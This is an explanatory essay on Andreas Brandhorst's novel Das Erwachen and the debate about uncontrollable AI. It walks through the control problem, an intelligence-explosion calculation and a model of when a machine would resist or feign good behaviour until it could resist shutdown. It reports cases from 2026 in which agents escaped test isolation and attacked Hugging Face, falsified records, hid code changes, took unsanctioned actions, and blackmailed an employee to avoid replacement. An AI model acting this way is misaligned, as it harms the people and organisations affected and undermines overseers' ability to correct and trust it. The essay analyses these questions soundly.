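# Andreas Brandhorst's public warnings about uncontrollable AI

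## Brandhorst, Das Erwachen and the idea of a machine beyond control

Andreas Brandhorst, born in 1956, is a German science fiction writer who also translates from English into German. His short story "Die Planktonfischer" won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, a German science fiction award, in 1983. Much of his later work is set in distant futures, including the Kantaki novels of 2004 to 2008, two volumes for the long-running series *Perry Rhodan*, and space novels such as *Omni*. *Das Erwachen* ("The Awakening"; Brandhorst, 2017), a thriller that the Munich publisher Piper released in October 2017, is set closer to the present, in Hamburg, Rome and Hawaii in 2031. It imagines a machine intelligence that arises in the world's computer networks and nobody seems able to stop. Any account of his public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) has to start with this book, because its characters discuss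 the whole argument at length, including the objections.

Brandhorst has since written both kinds of novel. The hero of *Der Riss* (2024) is a hacker who breaks into the Pentagon's computers and ends up in a secret project looking for proof that reality is a simulation. *Origin* (2025) is set among the planets again.

### Superintelligence, control and the arithmetic of an explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, in German *Superintelligenz*, means an AI that outperforms humans in practically every intellectual field, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Neither definition requires consciousness or ill will, though Brandhorst's characters often conflate these with intelligence.

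The control problem is the question of how people could direct, correct or stop an AI more capable than they are. People can switch off an ordinary machine, but a very capable system pursuing a goal might foresee being switched off and work out that this would keep it from reaching the goal. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend, which would give them less reason to shut it down. Both problems become more pressing with AI agents. A program that only answers questions can mislead people, but an agent can also act directly, using software and networks to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

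Then there is speed. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability that follows if an AI improves itself and each improvement speeds up the next. The idea sounds mystical and is really a piece of school arithmetic. Suppose the first self-improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The second takes 6 months, the third 3, the fourth six weeks. The sum

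12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …

never passes 24, so all the improvements, however many there are, fit within two years. The tenth would take about 17 hours. Now suppose each improvement takes as long as the last. That gives one a year and ten in a decade, and there is no explosion. People would have twelve months after every step in which to test the new version and correct it.

If the first step takes *a* months and each later step takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, the total is *a*/(1 − *r*), provided *r* is below 1. With a first step of 12 months, the total is 24 months if *r* is one half and 120 months if *r* is nine tenths. So the dispute is largely about *r*, and nobody can deduce *r* from the fact that a machine is clever. Experiments take time, new chips take longer, and the easy improvements may well come first. The size of the steps also matters. If each improvement adds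 only half as much ability as the one before, even an endless series adds up to no more than twice the first gain.

### A cyberweapon gets loose

The main story of *Das Erwachen* begins with a program smaller than a megabyte. It reaches a badly protected server in Watamu, Kenya, infects the system files and sends out copies, which send out copies of their own. The chapter headings then count down from "minus nine".

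Axel Krohn, the central figure, runs a small computer games company in Hamburg as a front for selling hacking tools on the darknet under the name AK47. One night he goes to the old harbour to sell access to the European Central Bank's computers for a million euros and finds two men shot dead. He takes a data stick from one man's pocket and discovers that it holds administrator passwords for LivingMagic, the market leader in virtual-reality games. He then finds a hidden 1.5-terabyte directory named Mephisto on LivingMagic's server.

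Mephisto is a US National Security Agency plan for a first strike in a global cyberwar. It includes adaptive viruses, which alter themselves to get into a computer system, then open back doors and allow the machine to be controlled remotely. The planners want to capture the enemy's weapons and use them against the enemy, rather than destroy them. Reading the files, Krohn estimates that if sabotage on this scale cut off a large city's electricity and running water, its inhabitants would last a few days.

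According to Audible's blurb for the audiobook edition of *Das Erwachen* (2017), Krohn then accidentally releases a virus that links countless powerful computers around the world. Breakdowns multiply on every continent, and governments blame one another. By the time it becomes clear that a new consciousness is forming in the machines, humanity's fate already looks settled. Krohn tries to find out what has happened with Giselle Leroy, a LivingMagic employee he first meets when she points a pistol at him.

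In *Das Erwachen*, nobody sets out to build a superintelligence. It results from a rivalry between states, a weapon that one of them has prepared in secret, and an accident. The warning therefore differs from the usual one, in which a laboratory improves its AI until the AI no longer depends on the laboratory. Much of the book concerns cyberwar and the habit of connecting everything to one network, and readers can take that part seriously even if they find the sudden emergence of a machine mind far-fetched.

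The novel is also full of AI that causes no alarm. Elisa, the system of a United Nations cyber-defence unit, watches for attacks, sifts captured data and teases its human colleague about his nickname in a voice he cannot tell from a person's. It resembles what is now called an AI agent. The only worry about it is bureaucratic. American intelligence services can read its databases, so the head of the unit has two men do some of the decryption by hand.

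### The case for alarm, over scallops

The warning comes in a restaurant near the Colosseum. Viktoria Jorun Dahl runs an institute for peace and security in Rome and is a month away from a speech to the UN General Assembly. Mortimer Swift, who represents the Hawking Foundation of New Zealand, has asked for a meeting eleven times in five months. Dahl gives him an hour because his foundation is offering her institute an initial ten million euros.

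Swift starts with a fable. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide that an owl could do the heavy work. One of them, the one-eyed Scronkfinkle, thinks they should first learn how to tame an owl. The elder, Pastus, replies that taming is difficult, so they had better look for an owl egg first and deal with the rest later. Most of the flock flies off to search, while Scronkfinkle and a few friends stay behind to work on taming, with little time and no owl to practise on.

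Engineers usually learn safety from failures. Swift argues that people have to solve the control problem before a superintelligence exists, and that they get only one attempt, because an unfriendly one would prevent them from switching it off or influencing it afterwards. Dahl sensibly objects that computers have backups, which have backups of their own, and that someone can pull the plug if all else fails. Swift answers that an intelligence able to take over every system on the network would take over the safety systems too, and that by the time anybody wants to pull the plug, it will be too late.

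This argument is incomplete. An intelligence that can reach a system over the network can't necessarily seize it, and in the restaurant Swift simply asks Dahl to imagine that it does. Brandhorst fills the gap elsewhere with Mephisto, a tool that people designed to seize systems. This works well in the story, but a real takeover would depend on somebody having such a tool or on the machine being able to invent one.

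Swift's intelligence explosion also differs somewhat from the one the arithmetic describes. He expects it because a newly awake machine would use the internet as its nervous system and absorb all human knowledge from the world's databases almost at once. That single large gain could start a process of self-improvement, but it can't be repeated, and Swift does not explain what would make each later step faster than the last. He does not rely on faster hardware either, and expects single computers to reach only four or five times their present power in twenty or thirty years. He ties the whole development to the machine becoming conscious, which the definition of superintelligence does not require. If anything, this weakens his case, because a reader who doubts that machines can be conscious may dismiss the danger as well.

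He is more careful about motives, saying that a machine intelligence need not be unfriendly but could be, particularly if it felt threatened by people. He concludes that humanity may not take even the slightest risk. Nobody could meet that demand if, as he also says, such an intelligence could emerge at any moment and the internet cannot be turned off. Yet he asks only that specialists around the world start work on the control problem and that Dahl use her speech to call for this.

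Dahl's sharpest point concerns Elon Musk, whom Swift cites as a prominent voice of warning. She has read up on him and notes that he and other entrepreneurs put more than a billion dollars into OpenAI in 2015, and that he also helped finance Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain. She asks whether the warning might be clever marketing. Swift compliments her on being well informed and changes the subject without answering.

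As they leave, she asks how the fable ends. He says it has no ending yet, then adds that if the owl hatched before the sparrows had learned to tame it, it would eat them.

A footnote gives the fable's source as *Superintelligenz* (Suhrkamp, 2014), the German edition of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that people owe their dominant position on Earth to a fairly small advantage in general intelligence over other animals, and that a machine with a comparable advantage over people could become very powerful, much as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. German readers therefore had the full philosophical case three years before the thriller, and a shorter treatment in a 2015 discussion paper by Adriano Mannino and colleagues on the opportunities and risks of AI. Brandhorst gave the subject a plot and brought it to people who might never open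 a book from Suhrkamp.

### Five quotations and a question from 1943

Brandhorst prints five quotations before the story starts. Among them, Stephen Hawking feared in December 2014 that real artificial intelligence could mean the end of humanity. Steve Wozniak of Apple expected computers to take over from slow humans to manage companies more efficiently. Clive Sinclair, who developed the ZX home computers, thought survival would become enormously difficult once machines surpassed people. In August 2014, Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

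The fifth quotation, from Sergey Brin of Google in November 2002, does not fit with the others. Brin hopes there will never be a fault like the one that made HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kill the spaceship's crew. He adds that he and his colleagues are aiming for this kind of AI and have come part of the way. It is the most interesting of the five because Brin expresses both the hope and the ambition. The page is weak evidence, since it shows only that a physicist and four technology entrepreneurs are worried, or partly worried, and none of the quotations gives a mechanism or a likelihood.

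The prologue takes place at a war-bond rally in Virginia in 1943. Jeremy Hampstead, whom the army has rejected because of a bad foot, dreams of calculating machines so fast that they begin to think. He imagines them doing the heavy factory work and ending poverty and war. One day machines will be everywhere like an ocean, he says, and a small drop will be enough to change everything. (That drop is the little program that arrives in Kenya 88 years later, which Brandhorst describes with the same image.) His fiancée Lucy wonders what would happen if someone like Hitler had such machines. Jeremy answers that they would not obey such a man, because they think too quickly and too well. Lucy then asks "who controls them" if they can decide for themselves whom to obey.

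It is a better statement of the control problem than anything Swift offers with his briefcase and 1,812-page report. Jeremy's comfort depends on the machines being good judges of character. The independence that would let them refuse a tyrant's orders would also let them refuse everyone else's, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that they would choose well. Yet if they were strictly obedient, they would carry out the orders of someone like Hitler.

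The novel doesn't establish how much of this Brandhorst believes. He wrote both Swift, who has a cause and a budget, and Dahl, who has doubts. He put Musk's warning at the front of the book and then had Dahl ask whether Musk's warnings were marketing. Hawking's sentence appears among the opening quotations, and Swift later repeats it. This suggests that Brandhorst has some sympathy for the warning, but a thriller writer needs the threat to sound convincing whatever he thinks of it.

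Brandhorst's other novels do not settle the question either. Piper published *Die Eskalation* in 2020 and *Mars Discovery* in 2021. The second is named after a spaceship that is already on its way to Mars in *Das Erwachen*, under a Captain Eleonora. She returns as Eleonora Delle Grazie, but on Mars she finds an alien artefact. In the prologue of *Origin*, the AI of a space station near Neptune acts as a good assistant should, reporting a strange signal, going through the data when the crew ask, and marking its guesses as speculation.

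## What Brandhorst says in interviews and essays

Searches of the science fiction sites Tor Online, diezukunft.de and Literatopia, and of Brandhorst's own website, found no interview or essay in which he discusses AI, so there is no dated statement to quote. He may well have discussed it on the radio or with a regional newspaper when *Das Erwachen* came out, as novelists often do with a new book.

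The searches found two items about Brandhorst, but neither helps much. Author Wars' *Andreas Brandhorst (geb. 1956)* is a catalogue entry for an interview that Thomas M. Loock contributed to a German science fiction reader in 1983. Brandhorst was then in his twenties, and the interview predates the novel by 34 years.

The other item is an article by Lukas Jenkner about Brandhorst's new trilogy, *Eternia*. The Stuttgarter Zeitung published it as *Andreas Brandhorst* on 19 October 2026, and the Lausitzer Rundschau also ran it. Jenkner places the trilogy "am Puls bewegter Zeiten" (on the pulse of turbulent times) and finds it closer to the present than it first appears. This is a journalist's opinion of the books, and "turbulent times" may not refer to AI. The headline and introduction do not mention AI, and the rest of the article is available only to subscribers.

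The proposals in *Das Erwachen* are Swift's and the hopes are Jeremy Hampstead's, so they don't establish what Brandhorst himself believes. Piper's description of the book as "hochaktuell" (highly topical) was the publisher's sales pitch. Brandhorst may believe, as one would expect from the novel's author, that a superintelligence could escape human control, that AI is advancing faster than the work on making it safe, and that the public should debate this before it is too late.

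Without statements from Brandhorst both before and after ChatGPT's release, there is also no way to tell whether it changed his mind. Reinhard Heil, introducing an interview with another German science fiction writer, Karl von Wendt, observes that uncontrollable AI was long only a theme of science fiction, and that politicians and the media now argue about it more and more, especially since the success of chatbots like ChatGPT. Brandhorst, who wrote about the danger in a 2017 novel, might feel vindicated by this, or might find real chatbots tamer than the machine in his book.

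### The control argument, step by step

Readers can still judge the warning that people associate with the novel on its merits. It has four steps: people can build a superintelligence, it would outthink them, its goals might differ from theirs, and they could then not stop it. No statement by Brandhorst is available for any of these steps, so this is the general argument, without Swift's assumption that the machine becomes conscious.

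The human brain proves that matter can think at the human level, which is good evidence that AGI is possible but weaker evidence that superintelligence is. However, the brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. A data centre has neither constraint, and it would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence happened to be the highest possible.

The argument also requires that people keep trying to build superintelligence. acTVism's *Forscher warnt: „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten“* (2025) ("Researcher warns: superhuman AI would kill us all") is the German transcript of an interview with a researcher, evidently Nate Soares, who has no doubt that they will. He says that AI companies were founded to build AGI and superintelligence and are open about it. In October 2025 he described the gold medal that language models had won at the International Mathematical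 Olympiad that summer as high in the human range but not beyond it. AI has advanced considerably in mathematics since then. None of this shows when superintelligence will arrive. The argument would still hold if it took another century, but it would no longer be urgent.

A superintelligence is by definition smarter than its makers, but they number in the thousands, have powerful computers of their own and start with large advantages. They can copy the machine, run it through the same situation a thousand times, record everything it does and keep it off the network. A much stronger chess player can lose after giving away a queen, so the machine's lead has to be big enough to overcome these advantages. It also has to include the skills that matter in such a contest, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and hiding its intentions. A system on the way to superintelligence might be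 superb at chemistry and hopeless at deceit, in which case people would have a decent chance of detecting its deception.

The step about goals does not require malice. Soares describes the harm as a side effect. An engineer who floods a valley to build a reservoir has nothing against the village at the bottom. This argument is better than Swift's account of a machine that feels threatened, because it applies equally to a machine that feels nothing. It assumes that great intelligence is compatible with goals people would find pointless or awful, and that training does not reliably give a machine the goals its makers intended.

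The next step also requires more than the possibility that the machine's goals differ from ours, which is almost impossible to deny. The goals must actually differ, and in a way that brings the machine into conflict with people. Many differences would be harmless. For example, a machine devoted to finding prime numbers could probably live alongside us if it did not need our electricity.

### Why a machine might wait

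Could people stop it? A small calculation helps. Suppose the machine expects to reach its goal with probability *p* if it keeps running, and with a lower probability *q* if people switch it off. If it behaves itself, they leave it running with probability *t*. If it resists, it succeeds with probability *s* and keeps running, and if it fails they switch it off. Its chances of reaching the goal are then

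behaving: *q* + *t*(*p* − *q*)

resisting: *q* + *s*(*p* − *q*)

Resisting is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than *t*. The values of *p* and *q* don't matter, so the result is the same whether being switched off would ruin the machine's plans or only slightly hinder them. If there is a 95% chance that people will leave the machine running, it should resist only if its chance of success is above 95%. If they are certain to switch it off, it should resist even with a 1% chance of success.

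This is a crude model of a single decision by a machine that pursues only its goal, but it explains why good behaviour in a weak machine is ambiguous. The machine may share its makers' goals, or it may have calculated that its odds are poor for now. If its abilities grow and people go on trusting it, *s* can gradually pass *t* without any visible warning. Swift's claim that people get only one attempt makes more sense in this light, because they may still be facing their first real test after years of practice on well-behaved machines.

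In the model, a machine whose goal includes leaving the decision to people loses nothing by being switched off when they want it off. Then *p* is not greater than *q*, and the machine no longer has a reason to resist. Alignment would have to give the machine such a goal before *s* became large. Even a machine with a strong motive to resist needs somewhere to run, electricity and, at least at first, people to repair things. The claim that nobody could stop it assumes that it can secure all this before people notice, or can persuade them to provide it.

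The warning comes true only if all four steps happen, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, the result is about 6 percent. Even a 6 percent chance of a catastrophe on this scale would be alarming, and ample reason to fund research. It is harder to say whether it would justify giving up the benefits of more capable AI, partly because that depends on how large those benefits are.

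### What caution would involve

The complaint that progress is too fast and safety work too weak also includes a claim about timing. Suppose the control problem needs 15 more years of work at the present rate and superintelligence is 10 years away. A five-year delay would close the gap if safety work continued in the meantime. Adding 50% more researchers would also close it if the work could be divided evenly among them, but research seldom can be. Nobody knows either number, and someone who thinks the control problem needs only five years of work has no reason on these grounds to slow AI development.

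Caution could take several forms, depending on which step toward losing control one hopes to prevent. Governments could limit the training of more capable systems. Companies could keep existing systems off open networks and rehearse shutting them down, which would preserve some of people's initial advantages. More funding for alignment research would address the machine's goals directly.

One reason to argue about this in public as well as inside the companies is that people who have no say in building the machine would share the danger. The publisher's description of Bostrom's *Superintelligenz* calls for collective action before the genie is out of the bottle, "also jetzt!" (so now!). Collective action matters particularly for the five-year delay, because if only one company stopped, superintelligence might arrive almost on schedule.

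## Where others disagree, and what the evidence shows

A delay is justified only if the danger is real, and people who study AI or write about it in German disagree about whether it is. They are debating the danger that *Das Erwachen* dramatises, but there is no sign that any of them was responding to Brandhorst.

### Could AI escape control?

Karl von Wendt, who writes novels as Karl Olsberg, earned a doctorate on AI in 1988 and founded several companies in the field. In Heil and von Wendt's 2024 conversation, he defines an uncontrollable AI as one that makes decisions automatically and can counter or get around human attempts to correct it. Such an AI doesn't have to be smarter than people at everything. It might be unable to fry an egg but still manipulate people well enough to get what it needs, or it might have spread through the technical infrastructure like a virus, which is more or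 less how *Das Erwachen* begins.

Von Wendt begins with the analogy of building a house. Clients struggle to explain exactly what they want, the builder would like to do less work for the same money, and defects may take years to appear. He thinks all three problems are worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand builders and can't take it to court. Once an AI can also make plans, he considers a conflict almost inevitable, because nearly any goal gives it reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and gain influence. He conceded that GPT-4 and Gemini did not yet pursue such long-term plans, but feared that AI could do so within the decade.

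Sarah Spiekermann runs an institute for information systems and society at Vienna's University of Economics and Business. She told the Austrian magazine profil in *„… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert“* (2025) ("... then we are at the mercy of the machines") that none of the prominent people warning about AI has explained what in their data points to a coming superintelligence. It is fair to ask for that explanation, because the public can't inspect the companies' systems and so tends to take the word of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton or of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Von Wendt could not give her such data either, since he says that his case comes from theory rather than from the technology.

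Spiekermann's other objections are weaker. She doubts that dead matter could come to life and become conscious, but the control argument does not require this, although Swift's version invites the objection. In August 2025 she also compared language models to an eloquent student who hasn't learned the material and bluffs through the exam by association. In November 2026 the American company Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that these Claude models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which a student could not do by bluffing.

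The neuroinformatics professor Christoph von der Malsburg defines intelligence as successfully pursuing fixed goals as circumstances change, which squirrels and pigeons do from birth. In hpd's *„Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen“* (2026) ("Present-day AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands"), he says that today's systems have no such goals, an objection that could hold however many problems they solve. He says they also lack the brain's way of connecting an abstract aim with a concrete situation, which lets a child recognize Grandma in a few pencil strokes, and that giving them this ability would take a revolution in the technology.

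He recommends not letting AI set its own goals, and sees no need to give it a will to survive. He also finds talk of extinction incoherent, because a fully intelligent AI would realise that it depends on a world economy that humans run. But this shows only that the AI would need people for now, which is consistent with an AI that cooperates until it has robots to repair the power lines. Nor does depending on people mean obeying them, just as a country that depends on imported oil doesn't usually take orders from the exporter.

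The disagreement about goals is sharper. Von der Malsburg treats the will to survive as something designers can leave out, whereas von Wendt expects a planning system with almost any goal to develop it, even if its designers didn't intend it.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR, investigated what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been looking for information about how the scoring worked. OpenAI had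 earlier said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Nobody had given the agents the goal of attacking anyone. The attack was a step towards a good score, and some agents joined in after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. This supports von Wendt's point about subgoals, but hardly his point about survival. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own score to get information for the others. The LessWrong forum's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

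Spiekermann would probably object to the verbs here, since she criticises computer scientists for writing that machines "think", "cheat" or "outwit". The account doesn't need these verbs. Hundreds of running programs attacked another company's systems, which is the same problem for that company whether or not the programs wanted anything.

The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report flags any important removal.

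Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted forms on real websites when it should not have, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) recounts a case in which a Claude model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to recall someone matching the description.

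In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that the year's best-known incidents show the limits of AI's general intelligence. People whose plans keep hitting obstacles can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense. A language model, they say, continues a plot that its instructions began and cannot find the plot absurd. The police tip fits this reading well, because there was a form and the model filled it in. Archer and Suhendra also expect a truly general intelligence to question a ruinous command. In the 1943 prologue, Jeremy Hampstead likewise hopes that good judgement will come with cleverness. But a system could be very good at breaking into computers without ever questioning whether it should, and that would be dangerous whether or not it counts as generally intelligent.

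The measured rate of such incidents depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Those runs were hacking tests with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million of the company's own transcripts, which found four break-ins and nothing else as serious. That is fewer than one in 100 million, but the transcripts include a great many tasks that gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything.

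It also matters whether the agents knew they were acting in the real world. Before the four break-ins, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it anyway. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the British institute did not know when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. An agent that attacks a real target it believes is simulated has checked badly, which is a different fault from indifference to the victim.

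Suppose an incident like the one in July was 90% likely if von Wendt is right that planning systems pick up harmful subgoals, and 45% likely if he is wrong. Someone who started with even odds should now favour his view by two to one. But the incident adds almost no support to the further claim that a sufficiently capable AI, such as a superintelligence, could get around everything people do to stop it, because present agents were about as likely to behave this way whether or not that claim is true. More capable successors might understand their instructions better. They might also be better at hiding what they do, whereas the July agents left more than 70,000 messages and files that investigators could read.

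In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. This bears directly on control, because being able to record everything a machine does is one of its makers' main advantages, and they lose some of that advantage if the machine can edit the recording.

### Is progress outrunning safety work?

The Remote Labor Index is a useful measure of progress because it consists of real freelance jobs. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (roughly "The big ranking of AI at work", 2026), a Chinese report, describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

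In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, more than six times that rate, but it still failed on over four-fifths of the projects.

Some of the rise came from changes outside the models. For the July result, the testers added another agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project, against $50 for its rivals. Although customers won't care where an improvement came from, forecasters should, because the gain from adding a critic for the first time can't be repeated.

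Freelance briefs also tell the worker what to produce, which many jobs do not. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks whose success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. They had leading agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

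Safety research has no comparable index, so nobody can calculate the gap between the two rates of progress. The evidence concerns particular failures that people have noticed, and a superintelligence might fail in ways nobody has thought to look for.

Developers can correct known failures. In an earlier test, a Claude model blackmailed an employee to prevent its own replacement. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic attributes the behaviour to internet texts that portray AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer show it. Thrillers such as *Das Erwachen* tell similar stories, so a novelist's warnings about hostile AI could make AI slightly more hostile, though nobody has shown that this book influenced a model.

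Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe other failures, in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that Anthropic introduced after its own incidents. The filter blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. This is sensible, and engineers usually learn safety from incidents in this way, but Swift thinks that approach will not work with a superintelligence.

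Serious failures could increase even if the failure rate falls steadily. If safety work halves that rate each year while companies give agents four times as many tasks, the number of serious failures doubles. The Remote Labor Index suggests that the number of tasks worth giving to agents is rising quickly. The complaint that safety work lags therefore looks sound for now, although nobody can say how large the gap is or how fast it is changing.

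### Is loss of control the right danger to debate?

While Brandhorst warns of uncontrollable AI, Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician at Osnabrück University, sees the danger in the growing ties between technology companies and the state, in AI as a "Menschensortiertechnologie" (a technology for sorting people), and in fascist tendencies around influential figures in AI. *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie* (Mühlhoff, 2026) summarizes his appearance on Swiss television, where he stated these views.

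This danger can arise without a superintelligence. To sort people into the deserving and the suspicious, an authority needs only a database, a contract with a software company and officials who stop questioning the scores. Alignment does not help, because the software already does what its owners intend. In *Das Erwachen*, Lucy's question about Hitler comes closest to this worry.

Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a 2026 case in which the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled them for every customer. This may reassure people who fear runaway machines, although cutting off customers is much easier than stopping a machine that resists. Those who share Mühlhoff's concern will notice how few people controlled access to the models. But this is only one case, and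 the government was giving a company orders, which is not quite the partnership that worries him.

Spiekermann thinks talk of superintelligence distracts from real problems, above all in education. She gave 40 students an oral exam, and 39 could not answer a simple question because, she says, they had prepared with AI. This comes from a single round of exams, and she admits she can't prove the students used AI. It is weaker evidence than she asks for from people who warn about superintelligence.

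Von Wendt understands why people distrust Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who warn of the danger while helping to create it. He points out that more than 200 scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a call in May 2023 to take the existential risks of AI as seriously as nuclear war or a pandemic, and he would rather debate their arguments than their motives. The charge of distraction also assumes that worrying about uncontrollable AI reduces attention to other AI risks. Heil, who puts the sceptics' case to him, remarks that German institutions had studied AI risks intensively but paid less attention to uncontrollable AI. At least in Germany in 2024, then, concern about uncontrollable AI doesn't seem to have displaced work on other risks.

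Kapoor and colleagues think AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want many defences, of which alignment is only one. They think resilience, a society's ability to absorb damage and recover, should become central.

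They call resilience the most neglected defence. That is debatable in terms of funding, since Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". But a funding commitment doesn't by itself protect infrastructure such as a power grid, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

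This proposal should appeal to readers of *Das Erwachen*, because the novel's disaster spreads through badly protected systems that somebody had connected to one network. In the control argument, a waterworks that staff can run by hand also lowers *s*, the chance that a machine resisting its makers would succeed, and so gives the machine less reason to try. But if people get only one attempt, as Swift says, a plan for recovering afterwards is useless. The case for resilience therefore depends on whether the bottlenecks would delay even a very capable AI long enough for people to respond.

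The camps are closer on policy than their forecasts suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and reject the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Yet *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), which compares that view with a scenario of very rapid progress, recommends keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, making developers more transparent, bringing in independent auditors and preventing unmonitored self-improvement. Von Wendt would go further: he supports a moratorium on general AI and would put the money into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does not need to plan long-term.

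In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Brandhorst has no known list of demands to compare with it, and the closest thing is what Swift asks of Dahl in the restaurant. Swift wants more safety work without restricting the developers, whereas the employees want a way to slow the developers down. The employees are also trying to address the intelligence explosion directly, since automated development could set it off. Dahl's question about clever marketing applies less easily to people who want limits on their own work, although a slowdown that bound every company might benefit those already ahead.
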